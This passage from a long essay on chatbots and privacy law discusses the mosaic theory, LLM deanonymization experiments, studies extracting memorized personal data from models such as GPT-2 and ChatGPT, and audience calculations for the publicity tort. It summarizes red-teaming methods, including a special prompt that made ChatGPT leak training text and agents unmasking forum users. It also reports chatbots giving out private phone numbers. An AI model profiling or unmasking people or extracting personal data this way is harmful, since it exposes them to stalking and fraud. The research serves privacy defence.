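A chatbot that searches the web can put together a profile of a named person in one session. It finds pages about the person, reads them and writes a summary, so a single user ends up with information that was scattered across those pages. The mosaic theory describes this situation.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) call this direct attribute aggregation in *Position*, a paper arguing that privacy is not just about memorization. In their example, ChatGPT's deep research feature, which reads many web pages before writing a report, found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Even a fact this trivial could help a thief take over an account, because some websites ask for a pet's name as a security question when a customer forgets a password.

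Mireshghallah and Li also describe the AI search feature on Weibo, a Chinese social network with 256 million daily users, which summarises what people have posted. In April 2025 users discovered that searching for an account name could bring up personal details about its owner. Some suspected that the feature also drew on private posts, but this is reported only as a suspicion. Even if it used only public posts, it combined years of scattered remarks into a description a stranger could read in a minute.

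Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of disclosure. Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Only 0.2 percent, or about three papers, dealt mainly with aggregation, while 48.4 percent dealt with leaks of training data. A person checked 50 of the classifications and found 96 percent correct. A few errors could change the count of aggregation papers a great deal, but they would not close the gap between the two subjects.

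Futurism asked Grok for the home addresses of 33 people, but testing for a single fact doesn't show what happens when someone asks a chatbot for many facts about one person. A chatbot that refuses to give an address may still reveal someone's employer, children's school and usual running route, which a stalker could combine to work out where to wait.

The publicity tort fits such a profile poorly. If every fact in it came from an open web page, the company can say that the facts were already public. *Reporters Committee* supports an answer to that argument, but even if a court accepted that the combination was new, only one person received it. Publicity would require many users to ask about the same person and receive much the same profile, which could happen to somebody briefly in the news but is unlikely for most private individuals.

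### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Practical obscurity also protects people who write under a pseudonym. Over several years, a person may mention their profession, home town and an illness on an internet forum, confident that nobody will bother to connect the remarks to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make that connection.

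The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave AI agents with web search a description of each user. The agents correctly named 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person for 25, and declined to guess for the rest. About nine in ten of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost one to four dollars.

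For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to unmask truly pseudonymous forum users. But they did test the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published after removing some identifying details. Based on the researchers' own checks, the agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research.

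Another experiment comes closest to measuring a mosaic, and it shows that film reviews, which few people would call private, can together identify their author. The researchers took Reddit users who had discussed films and split each person's posts into two profiles. They then measured how often a system based on language models could match the two halves among 9,781 candidates while keeping at least 90 percent of its matches correct. The system matched 3.1 percent of people when the halves had only one film in common, and 48.1 percent when they had ten or more in common.

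The risk grows with each additional film, and the larger number is not a threshold. This supports Kerr's doubt that courts can find a natural place to draw the line. It also supports the theory's basic claim, because the harm depends on the collection and nobody would see it by examining the reviews one at a time.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for ordinary pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn profile are probably less careful about what they reveal than people trying to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than one person's separate accounts do. But the study used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones are more capable.

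Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity protecting pseudonymous users "no longer holds". The models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change is the lower cost. Alito made a similar point about GPS in *Jones*, observing that following someone for weeks had once been so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it.

The experiments tested deliberate attempts to identify the person behind an account, not what chatbots tell users who ask ordinary questions. AI companies could refuse requests to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably detect these requests, because much of the work looks like everyday summarising and searching.

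## Memorization and extraction: how often a model repeats a training fact

Nearly half of the AI privacy papers that Mireshghallah and Li classified study a different risk, that a model may repeat personal information from its training text. This research is directly relevant to repetition because the number of strangers who receive a recalled fact depends on how likely the fact is to appear in an answer.

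### What counts as memorized

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words, parts of words or a few digits. The probability of a passage, such as a phone number, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model has memorized a training passage if its weights hold enough information about that passage to make it unusually probable. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized passage. A model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract.

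Researchers usually test for extraction by splitting a training passage in two. They give the model the beginning, often 50 tokens (about 40 words), and check whether it continues with the exact ending. This is called discoverable extraction, and only someone who already has the training text can test for it.

In the standard extraction test, the model always picks the most probable next token, so each passage gets one result: the model reproduces it or doesn't. Chatbots usually sample the next token instead, so the same question can fail to produce a passage five times and produce it on the sixth.

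### The chance of at least one appearance

Suppose a passage has probability *p* of appearing in one attempt. It then fails to appear with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it fails to appear in all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability that it appears at least once is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, built a measure on this formula. They call a passage (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if a model given the beginning of the passage has a probability of at least *p* of producing the ending at least once in *n* attempts. Here *p* is the probability of success across all *n* attempts, not the chance per attempt.

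In one example, the open model Pythia 12B had a 16.2 percent chance per attempt of correctly completing a certain training passage, so someone would need about six attempts on average to see it. The chance of at least one success is 65 percent in six attempts and 95 percent in 17, which makes the passage (17, 0.95)-discoverably extractable. The standard yes-or-no test, which uses the model's top choice for each token, missed it. The correct token was the model's second choice at the 37th of the ending's 50 tokens, and the test's output departed from the passage at that point.

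The number of attempts rises quickly as the chance per attempt falls:

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|
| 16.2 percent | 17 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The attempts may come from one person or from many people who each ask once. If they all ask in the same way, the formula gives the same answer, so a measure designed with attackers in mind also applies to a chatbot with many ordinary users. The measure gives the chance that at least one person sees the passage, and the number of people who see it must be calculated separately.

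A determined person needs only one successful extraction. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can check many sensitive strings by other means, and someone with six candidate phone numbers can dial all six.

### Personal details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They generated 600,000 text samples, picked out 1,800 that looked suspiciously probable and checked them by hand, with OpenAI helping to confirm matches. They found 604 passages that GPT-2 had copied word for word from its training text.

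Of these passages, 46 contained the names of individuals, not counting people in the news. Another 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers or social media accounts, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. The figure for private individuals is a minimum, because the researchers checked only a small fraction of the samples.

Some of the extracted text came from a single document, and some was no longer on its original web page. Repetition within a document made extraction much easier. One training page repeated certain web addresses many times, and the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every tested address that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version reproduced none without extra help.

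GPT-2 also combined unrelated fragments of text. In one sample, it described a real murder but named a victim of a different shooting as the killer. One explanation for Fernando's calls is a similar mistake, in which a chatbot recalled a real mobile number and gave it as a pharmacy's.

By 2023 the obvious target for extraction was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to converse instead of just continuing text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first tried the methods that had worked on earlier models. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens ChatGPT produced were part of a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, which seemed to show that conversational training had stopped the model from repeating its training data.

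The researchers then found an unusual kind of request that made the model abandon its conversational style. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different training passages. They labelled 15,000 of the outputs and found memorized personal information in 16.9 percent. They counted names, birthdays and web addresses as well as phone numbers, and they put the number of people affected in the dozens. The percentage describes outputs from this special request, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users saw personal information.

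Nasr and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages they knew it had memorized. It completed only 3.5 percent of them, while a closely related OpenAI model with less conversational training completed 75 percent. Conversational training had hidden most of the memorized text without removing it, so a model can retain training text even if it doesn't repeat it in response to ordinary questions.

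Of the commercial models the team tried, the 2023 method worked only on that one. The researchers told OpenAI about it and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT has since moved to newer models, so these counts describe an older version. Later research has concentrated on two weaknesses in the early studies: they provided little evidence about ordinary use, and they could not always distinguish recalled text from text that a good model could have guessed.

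### Comparing with text the model never saw

A model can produce a sentence from its training text without having memorized it, because many English sentences are predictable and some prompts reveal the answer. In an extreme case, a researcher could include a training passage in the prompt, ask the chatbot to repeat it, and wrongly count the output as an extraction.

An earlier study searched for short prompts that would make a model produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and treated success as evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Meta's Llama 2 13B. The same method also got the model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

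Researchers separate memorization from prediction by running the same test on training passages and on similar passages that the model cannot have seen. The success rate on the unseen passages measures how often the model succeeds by prediction alone, so only success beyond that rate is evidence of memorization.

They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training text is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before training ended and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it ended. The model read 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly.

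- For endings of 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages. The false-positive floor, calculated from the unseen passages, was 1.84 percent.
- For endings of 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages, against a floor of 0.04 percent.

Prediction alone could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent recall of short endings and at most a twentieth of that of long endings. Even the figure for long endings is too high, because the floor is based on a single match, which was text the model had probably seen.

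Cooper and colleagues also require a minimum probability before they count a passage as memorized. The model must give it a higher probability than nearly all the unseen passages. At a strict setting, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95, while a 50-token ending needed only about nine in a million, because a model that is guessing almost never gets 50 tokens in a row right.

The comparison depends on the quality of the match. Recent text often quotes older text that may have been in the training data. A failed test also proves little, because the model may have memorized a passage that the prompt does not bring out.

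### Memorized passages that nobody will see

A long passage can count as memorized even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's handling of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training text, with its handling of a later book by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel. But only 12.3 percent of it was in passages that someone would have a 95 percent chance of obtaining word for word within 100,000 attempts.

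Some of the remaining passages had probabilities around 10<sup>−21</sup>. By the at-least-once formula, a 95 percent chance of seeing a particular one would require about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore use "extractable memorization" only for passages that are both memorized and obtainable within a realistic number of attempts.

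These probabilities apply to one way of prompting and one way of choosing tokens. A better prompt can make the same passage far more probable, as the ChatGPT study showed, though ordinary users don't search for better prompts. Cooper and colleagues also cite a method that extracts some improbable passages with about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

A private fact that a model is this unlikely to repeat has no audience, though it may still matter under data protection law, which can apply before anyone reads it.

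### Ordinary prompts

Extraction studies measure what somebody can force out of a model. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared this with what models repeat when nobody is trying to extract anything. They tested three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (weights) and checked every output against the models' full training text.

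At most 0.03 percent of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, compared with 0.14 to 0.52 percent when it was the opening of a training document. In three of four comparisons, the models copied about as much with no prompt, or only one common word, as they did with real openings. Most of the copied text was software licences, computer code and standard notices, which appear on many pages and reveal nothing private.

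The researchers collected ten outputs for each prompt, which allows a check on the at-least-once formula. When models continued real openings, 9.0 to 13.6 percent of outputs contained a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens. If every opening were equally likely to lead to copying, 61 to 77 percent of openings would produce such a stretch at least once in ten outputs. The actual figure was 21 to 36 percent, because some openings led to copying repeatedly while many others rarely did.

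The formula is correct for a single fixed probability, but these openings had very different ones. A model's average rate of copying is therefore a poor guide to the risk for one person's phone number, which may be far more or far less exposed than the average.

Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, meaning models that developers have not yet trained to converse. They warn against applying the results to chat models, which may repeat training facts more or less often.

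### Clues in the prompt

Personal data need a stricter version of the matched comparison, because the prompt often contains part of the answer. If a web page lists a fax number ending in 4410 and then a phone number ending in 4411, a model prompted with the fax number can nearly produce the phone number by copying.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, controlled for such clues. They tested three multilingual models of 560 million to 13 billion parameters on phone numbers and email addresses taken from the models' public training text in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens before a number or address, and the model had to produce it. They then measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained, using the longest string of characters the two shared.

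The 13-billion-parameter model recovered 118 phone numbers, or 0.23 percent of those tested. On average, the prompts for those 118 already contained a string matching 85 percent of the number, compared with 18 percent for the numbers it missed. When the researchers excluded prompts that contained much of the answer, recovery of both phone numbers and email addresses fell to near zero.

Asking for a person's details by name worked even less well. The models returned only a few phone numbers, all Russian, and in each case the digits were part of the person's email address. Most of the email addresses the models got right were Gmail addresses they could infer from the person's name.

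Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of personal phone numbers without naming anybody. Only 0.28 percent of the numbers from the largest model appeared in its training text. They consider that rate negligible, but it amounted to 2,074 numbers. They are right that such a list is nearly useless for finding a particular person, since nothing connects the numbers to names. But a customer trying to reach a pharmacy could dial one of the numbers without knowing whose it is.

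*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for models of similar size. The researchers tested seven models whose training text included emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They knew of 27,262 phone numbers in those emails, so they could check every number a model wrote against them.

When prompted for contact details, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote an average of 939 different phone-like numbers in 5,000 attempts, of which 15 were real Enron numbers. Counting everything that looks like a phone number would have overstated the leak of Enron numbers about sixtyfold, although the other 924 could include real numbers from elsewhere.

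GPT-J-6B, the largest model tested, also produced an average of 76 real numbers in 5,000 attempts when prompted with a blank email header. The header contains no digits, so the model could not have copied these numbers from the prompt.

Over all the tests, the seven models together recovered 1.4 percent of the phone numbers that occurred once in the training text and 26.3 percent of those that occurred at least 46 times. A number in an email signature can easily occur that often, because every reply copies the signature. This repetition may explain much of the difference from Luo and colleagues' result. Someone whose number appeared in one old advertisement is at much less risk than someone whose number is on every page of a business directory.

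### Larger models and later training

Luo and colleagues' largest model has 13 billion parameters, but companies deploy much larger models. The evidence on whether larger models recall more phone numbers is mixed. Makhlouf and colleagues found that email leaks rose steeply with model size, while phone leaks rose less regularly. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeat phone numbers exactly at a much lower rate than email addresses, with no link to model size. Models repeated area codes five times as often as full numbers.

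Large models retain some personal data. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) tested three models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions. After further training that rewarded correct answers to factual questions and contained no personal data, the models produced more of the Enron email addresses they had memorized.

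That study also used a matched comparison, a set of decoy addresses that the models had never seen, and the models never produced any of them. The models kept most of their reasoning ability and their habit of refusing improper requests, so the usual checks before a release would not have revealed the change. The result concerns email addresses from one American company and shows what researchers could extract, not what users receive. Even so, it is strong evidence against assuming that Luo and colleagues' near-zero rates hold for every larger model.

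Companies often continue training a model on more specialised text, which is called fine-tuning. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital records and other documents. Patients' names appeared only in the text the models read, not in the answers they were trained to give. To test for memorization, the researchers gave a model the words before a name and the name's first letter, then let it continue the text.

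Llama 3.2 1B produced 25 correct names before it had seen any of the records, because common names are easy to guess. After fine-tuning it produced 91, but each total included only 15 distinct names. The larger Llama 3.1 8B produced 83 correct names before fine-tuning and 48 after. A researcher who tested only the fine-tuned models would have counted every correct name as a leak.

How often a name occurred in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the small model produced it. This link is much weaker than the one Makhlouf and colleagues found for phone numbers. Szep and colleagues suggest that the text around a name and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. The best of several methods they tried for reducing memorization cut direct memorization by only about 40 percent.

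Further training may also affect phone numbers and email addresses differently. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on the Enron emails and then trained to follow instructions. Its recall of email addresses fell, while its recall of phone numbers stayed about the same or rose slightly in three of four tests. One possible reason is that instruction training changes what a model has learned about ordinary language, including the names and words in email addresses, but leaves strings of digits alone. Most chatbots may behave differently because they write from left to right, while this model fills gaps in a text.

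### What a single matching number can show

A nine-digit phone number is only a few tokens long, well under the 50 tokens at which Cooper and colleagues found almost no false positives.

Digits are harder to guess than prose, so if a researcher chose one Spanish mobile number in advance and a model produced it with no clues, luck would be a poor explanation. But people usually learn of these cases after a chatbot gives out a number that turns out to belong to someone. If about a third of possible mobile numbers are in use, about one in three invented numbers will belong to somebody by chance.

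Accidental matches are even more likely when a model has memorized part of a number. A company's phone numbers often share their first six digits. If a company holds 3,000 of the 10,000 numbers with a given six-digit prefix, a model that has memorized only the prefix and invents the last four digits will produce a real employee's number three times in ten. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that a model may have built some of the addresses and numbers they verified from a pattern, but they still count these as leaks because the output includes a real person's details either way.

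A single match between a model's output and a number in its training text cannot show whether the number came from that text, from a pattern or from chance. A better test would be to ask the same question many times and compare how often the number appears with how often similar numbers from outside the training text appear. The comparison numbers would need to look as regular as the original number, since models may favour certain sequences of digits.

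Phone numbers known to be absent from a model's training data are hard to find. Cooper and colleagues could use Wikipedia entries written after training ended, but a phone number issued after training may have appeared on the web under a previous owner, and usually only the developer could check whether it was in the training data.

Longer matches are better evidence of memorization. One passage that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. A model could produce one of these by chance, but not all five together.

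Where the number came from matters mainly because it affects what the company can do. If the current model memorized the number from an old directory, removing that directory from the next model's training text helps. If the model generates the number from a pattern or a tendency to produce certain digits, the company has to block the number in the model's answers instead.

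## From disclosure rate to audience: a worked calculation

Extraction studies measure how often a model produces a fact when somebody tries to obtain it. The number of people who learn the fact also depends on how many ask. The simplest estimate multiplies the two:

expected audience = relevant sessions × disclosure rate

A relevant session is one in which a user asks a question that the fact could answer. The disclosure rate is the probability that one such session reveals the fact. Multiplying this rate by the number of relevant sessions in a period, such as a year, gives the expected audience, which is the average number of sessions that reveal the fact in that period. Unlike the at-least-once formula, this product estimates how many people learn the fact, which is closer to what matters for the publicity tort.

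### Three illustrative cases

Every session count and disclosure rate in this table is an assumption made for illustration, not a measurement.

| Case | Relevant sessions a year (assumed) | Disclosure rate (assumed) | Expected audience a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known person, fact memorized by the model | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| Same person, fact on the web and retrieved | 50 | 30 percent | 15 |
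| Private number wrongly attached to popular business questions | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

At fifty sessions a year, somebody asks about the person roughly once a week. A chatbot relying only on its weights will disclose the fact about once in 200 years. If it finds the fact on a web page, the audience is 3,000 times larger. The assumed 30 percent disclosure rate for web search matches the share of correct home addresses that Grok gave in Futurism's small test.

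Fifteen recipients is close to both the 16 managers who were too few in *Bodah* and the roughly 20 letter readers who were enough in *Kinsey*. The one-year period is also arbitrary. Over five years, the same assumptions give 75 recipients, and the Restatement sets no period for counting recipients.

The misattributed phone number reaches the largest audience but is the weakest case for publicity, because its recipients learn nothing about the owner. The figure of 100 roughly fits Fernando's experience. He had eight contacts in three months, a pace of 32 a year, which implies about 100 recipients a year if a third of them used the number. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian reprint of Guo's article, describes another case, in which a Reddit user got calls for about a month from strangers wanting a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. Google's AI had apparently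 misdirected them.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 combines how often the chatbot gives a wrong number with how often the wrong number is this particular one. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) provides some evidence about how often chatbots send customers to the wrong place. It reports a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about some 151 brands. Risky websites, such as sites impersonating real shops, appeared in 4 percent of Gemini's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 15 percent of Perplexity's.

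Suppose a chatbot got phone numbers wrong as often as Gemini got websites wrong. In 100,000 sessions, 4,000 customers would get a wrong number. If one in 40 of those wrong answers contained Fernando's number, 100 customers would receive it. If the model instead picked evenly among the 190 million possible Spanish mobile numbers, the chance that any number came up twice would be only about 4 percent. The same error rate can therefore give one person's number to many customers or give out several thousand people's numbers once each.

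### How often people ask about particular people

No published study counts how many chatbot conversations seek information about particular private people, so the session counts in the table are guesses.

Economists at OpenAI and two universities ran the largest study of chatbot use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They used language models to sort about a million messages by topic. By mid-2025, 24 percent were in the category Seeking Information, up from 14 percent a year earlier. This category covers searches for people as well as current events, products and recipes. Users sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so roughly 630 million a day were in this category.

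The published data do not show how many of those 630 million were about private individuals. OpenAI's instructions to the classifier put questions about "well-known individuals" under the same label as historical events and other facts, and give Marie Curie as an example. They have no label for people who are not well known. An automated tool also removed personal information from the messages before classification, which protects the people mentioned but makes a question about a neighbour harder to tell from one about a senator.

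OpenAI separately sorts messages by work activity, using a US government list of 332 activities. One of them, investigating individuals' "background, behavior, or activities", is the closest thing to a count of people looking others up. But the first release gave shares only for US messages and merged rare activities into one group. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, shows only broad topics.

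Independent researchers have the same difficulty. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate study with the same title, collected 202,590 complete conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They classified 22.0 percent as seeking information, close to OpenAI's figure. But a script on each volunteer's computer removed names and contact details before upload, and none of the ten broad themes they found was looking people up. Their data also leave out people who use Gemini, the source of most of the disclosures Fernando could trace.

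A company could find the missing figure by counting these questions in its records before removing the names. It would then need to publish only the total.

Audiences can grow quickly even when a model's behaviour stays the same. ChatGPT's information-seeking messages increased about tenfold between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If questions about a person grew at the same pace, a constant disclosure rate would produce about ten times as many recipients. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, up from about 700 million a year earlier.

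### Ten million people, each with almost no audience

The little-known person with a memorized fact has an expected audience of only 0.005, but many people may be in that position. If ten million are, and the same assumptions hold for each, there are 500 million relevant sessions a year, and chatbots disclose about 50,000 private facts.

If every session is an independent draw, more than 9.9 million of those people have no recipient, about 49,800 have one, and about 120 have two or more.

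Fifty thousand disclosures a year add up to a large harm. If one in 1,000 leads to something serious, such as stalking or fraud, that harms 50 people a year. But the disclosures don't amount to publicity about any one person, because hardly anyone's information reaches more than one stranger.

The estimate of 500 million sessions is probably too high, because most private individuals are of little interest to anyone outside their own circle. That estimate implies about 1.4 million sessions a day, or roughly one in 460 of ChatGPT's information-seeking messages in June 2025 if each session contained one such message. With five sessions a year for each person instead of 50, the total falls to 5,000 disclosures.

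The assumption that everyone has the same disclosure rate matters more, because extraction studies have found that models repeat some passages far more readily than others. Suppose only 100,000 of the ten million had a memorized fact, and each fact appeared in one session out of 100. The total would still be 50,000 disclosures a year, but about 9,000 people would have their facts disclosed to two or more recipients. If instead the model disclosed only 1,000 people's facts, but did so in every session, each person's facts would reach 50 recipients, and a court might well consider that publicity. Because the total is the same in all three versions, a regulator who knew only the total could not tell whether anyone's facts had received publicity.

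### One researcher and a whole user base

A researcher testing a model may make 100,000 attempts. At a disclosure rate of 1 in 10,000, the researcher would expect to see the fact about the little-known person ten times and would almost certainly see it at least once. Real users, who ask about that person in 50 sessions a year, would need 2,000 years to make as many attempts. The researcher could correctly report that the model discloses the fact, even though its audience among users is close to zero.

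When a question is popular, the researcher may miss a private fact that reaches many people. Suppose a chatbot gives out a private phone number in one of every million answers to common questions about businesses, and people ask those questions 100 million times a year. About 100 people a year would receive the number, but a researcher who makes 100,000 attempts would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. In June 2025, ChatGPT users sent 100,000 messages every three or four seconds, though across all subjects.

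Hayes and colleagues suggest that one way to set a tolerable level of extraction risk is to ensure that an attacker would need more attempts than they have the resources to make. A company could enforce this by limiting how many queries each user may send. That would protect the little-known person from a determined attacker, but not the owner of the misattributed number, because each of the 100 million questions could come from a different customer who stays within the limit.

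### One model behind every answer

Multiplying the number of sessions by the disclosure rate gives the correct average audience even if the answers are correlated, but it doesn't show how far the actual audience may be from that average.

With a fixed rate of 1 in 1,000 and independent answers, 100,000 sessions a year would produce about 80 to 120 recipients in 19 years out of 20. Independence is a fair assumption for repeated draws from one model with one prompt. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 250 Wikipedia passages, generating 1,000 continuations for each, and the results matched their formula.

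Nobody knows the rate beforehand, and the same rate applies to everyone who uses a given model version. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new version gives out Fernando's number in one answer out of 100, and a 90 percent chance that it never does. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000 and the expected audience is still 100, but Fernando will have either about 1,000 recipients or none. For publicity, the useful figure is the probability that the audience passes some level, such as 20 or 500, which can't be calculated from the average alone.

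Sampling makes answers less alike. Without it, everyone who typed the same question into the same version of a chatbot would get the same answer, so the fact would reach all of them or none, unless the chatbot drew on something else, such as a web search.

Updates change the disclosure rate for everyone at once. ChatGPT has used several models, and Chatterji and colleagues note that OpenAI also occasionally updates a model's weights and its system prompt, the instructions that accompany every user's message. If an update in July raised the little-known person's rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected audience for that year would rise from 0.005 to about 0.25.

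Letting the chatbot search the web more often could have a much larger effect. If only one percent of the ten million people had their fact on a web page, and each gained 15 recipients a year, that would add 1.5 million disclosures to the original 50,000. Companies can also lower a disclosure rate quickly, for example by blocking a number after a complaint.

A yearly average hides these jumps. Fernando told Pérez Colomé that he started to worry because the messages and calls were becoming more frequent. A change to Gemini Flash could explain the increase, but so could more people using it to find shops.

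### Who asks, and whom they tell

The calculation counts sessions, not people. If 20 people account for the 50 sessions, and one of them, perhaps a former partner, asks 31 times while the others ask once each, the expected number of revealing sessions is still 15. But only about seven people are expected to learn the fact, and the former partner is practically certain to be one of them.

Recipients may also repeat what they learn. If each person who learns a fact tells an average of 0.5 other people, 15 recipients grow to 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + ... = 30 people. If the average is one or more, the fact keeps spreading until everyone who cares about it has heard it. The average also doesn't show rare events, such as one recipient posting a screenshot that thousands of people see.

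People mostly look up private individuals they already know or are about to deal with. Some will already know the fact, so the new audience is smaller than the calculated one. Those who don't belong to the "particular public" of *Beaumont*, but they count no more than strangers in the calculation.

People who know someone can also include more identifying details in their questions. Adding a person's town and employer to their name makes it easier for a web search to find the right person, and may bring out a memorized fact that the name alone would not. The disclosure rate may therefore be highest when the user knows the subject.

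## Differential privacy: a limit on what all conversations together can reveal

An expected audience depends on a disclosure rate that nobody knows in advance, but differential privacy sets a limit that holds even if the rate is unknown. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record from the personal data used in a procedure, such as training a model, changes the probability of any result only by a bounded amount. If a developer trains a model this way, the limit covers everything the model writes from its weights, no matter who asks or how often.

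### Reconstructing a database from harmless answers

The idea grew out of a 2003 result that is close to a mathematical version of the mosaic theory. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database with one yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people, such as whether they have a disease. Users can only ask how many people in a group of their choosing have the disease, and the system adds a small error to each answer as further protection.

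Suppose a user asks, for every possible group of people, how many are ill, and every answer is within *E* of the truth. The user can then look for an invented database that fits all the answers to within *E*. For the group of healthy people this database marks as ill, its count is the size of the group and the true count is zero. Both counts are within *E* of the same answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same reasoning applies to the ill people it marks as healthy, so the database is wrong about at most 4*E* people in all. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the user learns the correct status of at least 960.

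Nobody could ask about every group, because 1,000 people form 2<sup>1000</sup> of them. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, a computer can reconstruct almost the whole database from answers about randomly chosen groups. The number of questions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of people. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so answers that are typically off by five or ten give little protection.

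Each count is harmless on its own, but together the counts reveal nearly everyone's diagnosis. Kerr objected that courts had no way to say when a mosaic forms. For this kind of database, that depends on how many questions the system answers and how accurately. But this result assumes that one person holds all the answers, and chatbot users rarely ask such orderly questions.

The US Census Bureau used to swap some people's details between records before publishing its tables. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) describes research at the bureau which found that the published tables could still be used to re-identify a majority of Americans. The bureau switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census.

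### The definition

Nissim published the original definition in 2006 with Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith. The version in common use has two parameters, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

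Including one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ. Since e is about 2.718, this factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 22,000 when ε is 10. Including the record can also reduce the probability by at most the same factor, again apart from δ.

ε can also be read as a limit on what an observer can conclude. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain record was in the data, and then sees the result. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, they can become at most about 88 percent sure that the record was there. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995 percent, which is almost no limit.

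### How to train a model privately

The standard method comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, a 2016 paper by Martín Abadi and colleagues. It changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. The developer picks a batch of training examples at random.
2. For each example, a computer works out the gradient, meaning the small change to the weights that would make that example more probable.
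3. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length, so that no example can move the weights by more than a set amount.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the clipping length, and updates the weights.
5. It repeats this many thousands of times while keeping a running total of the privacy loss, known as accounting.

The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the batch. A grammatical pattern that occurs in thousands of examples pushes the weights in the same direction thousands of times, so it stands out from the noise. A phone number in a single example gets one limited push, and the noise mostly hides it. Selecting examples at random also helps, because an observer can't tell which batches included the example.

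### One guarantee for any number of sessions

Post-processing is the property of differential privacy that matters most for chatbots. Any calculation that uses a differentially private result, without going back to the data, has the same guarantee as that result. If a chatbot's weights are differentially private, a billion conversations based only on those weights reveal no more about the training data than releasing the weights once would.

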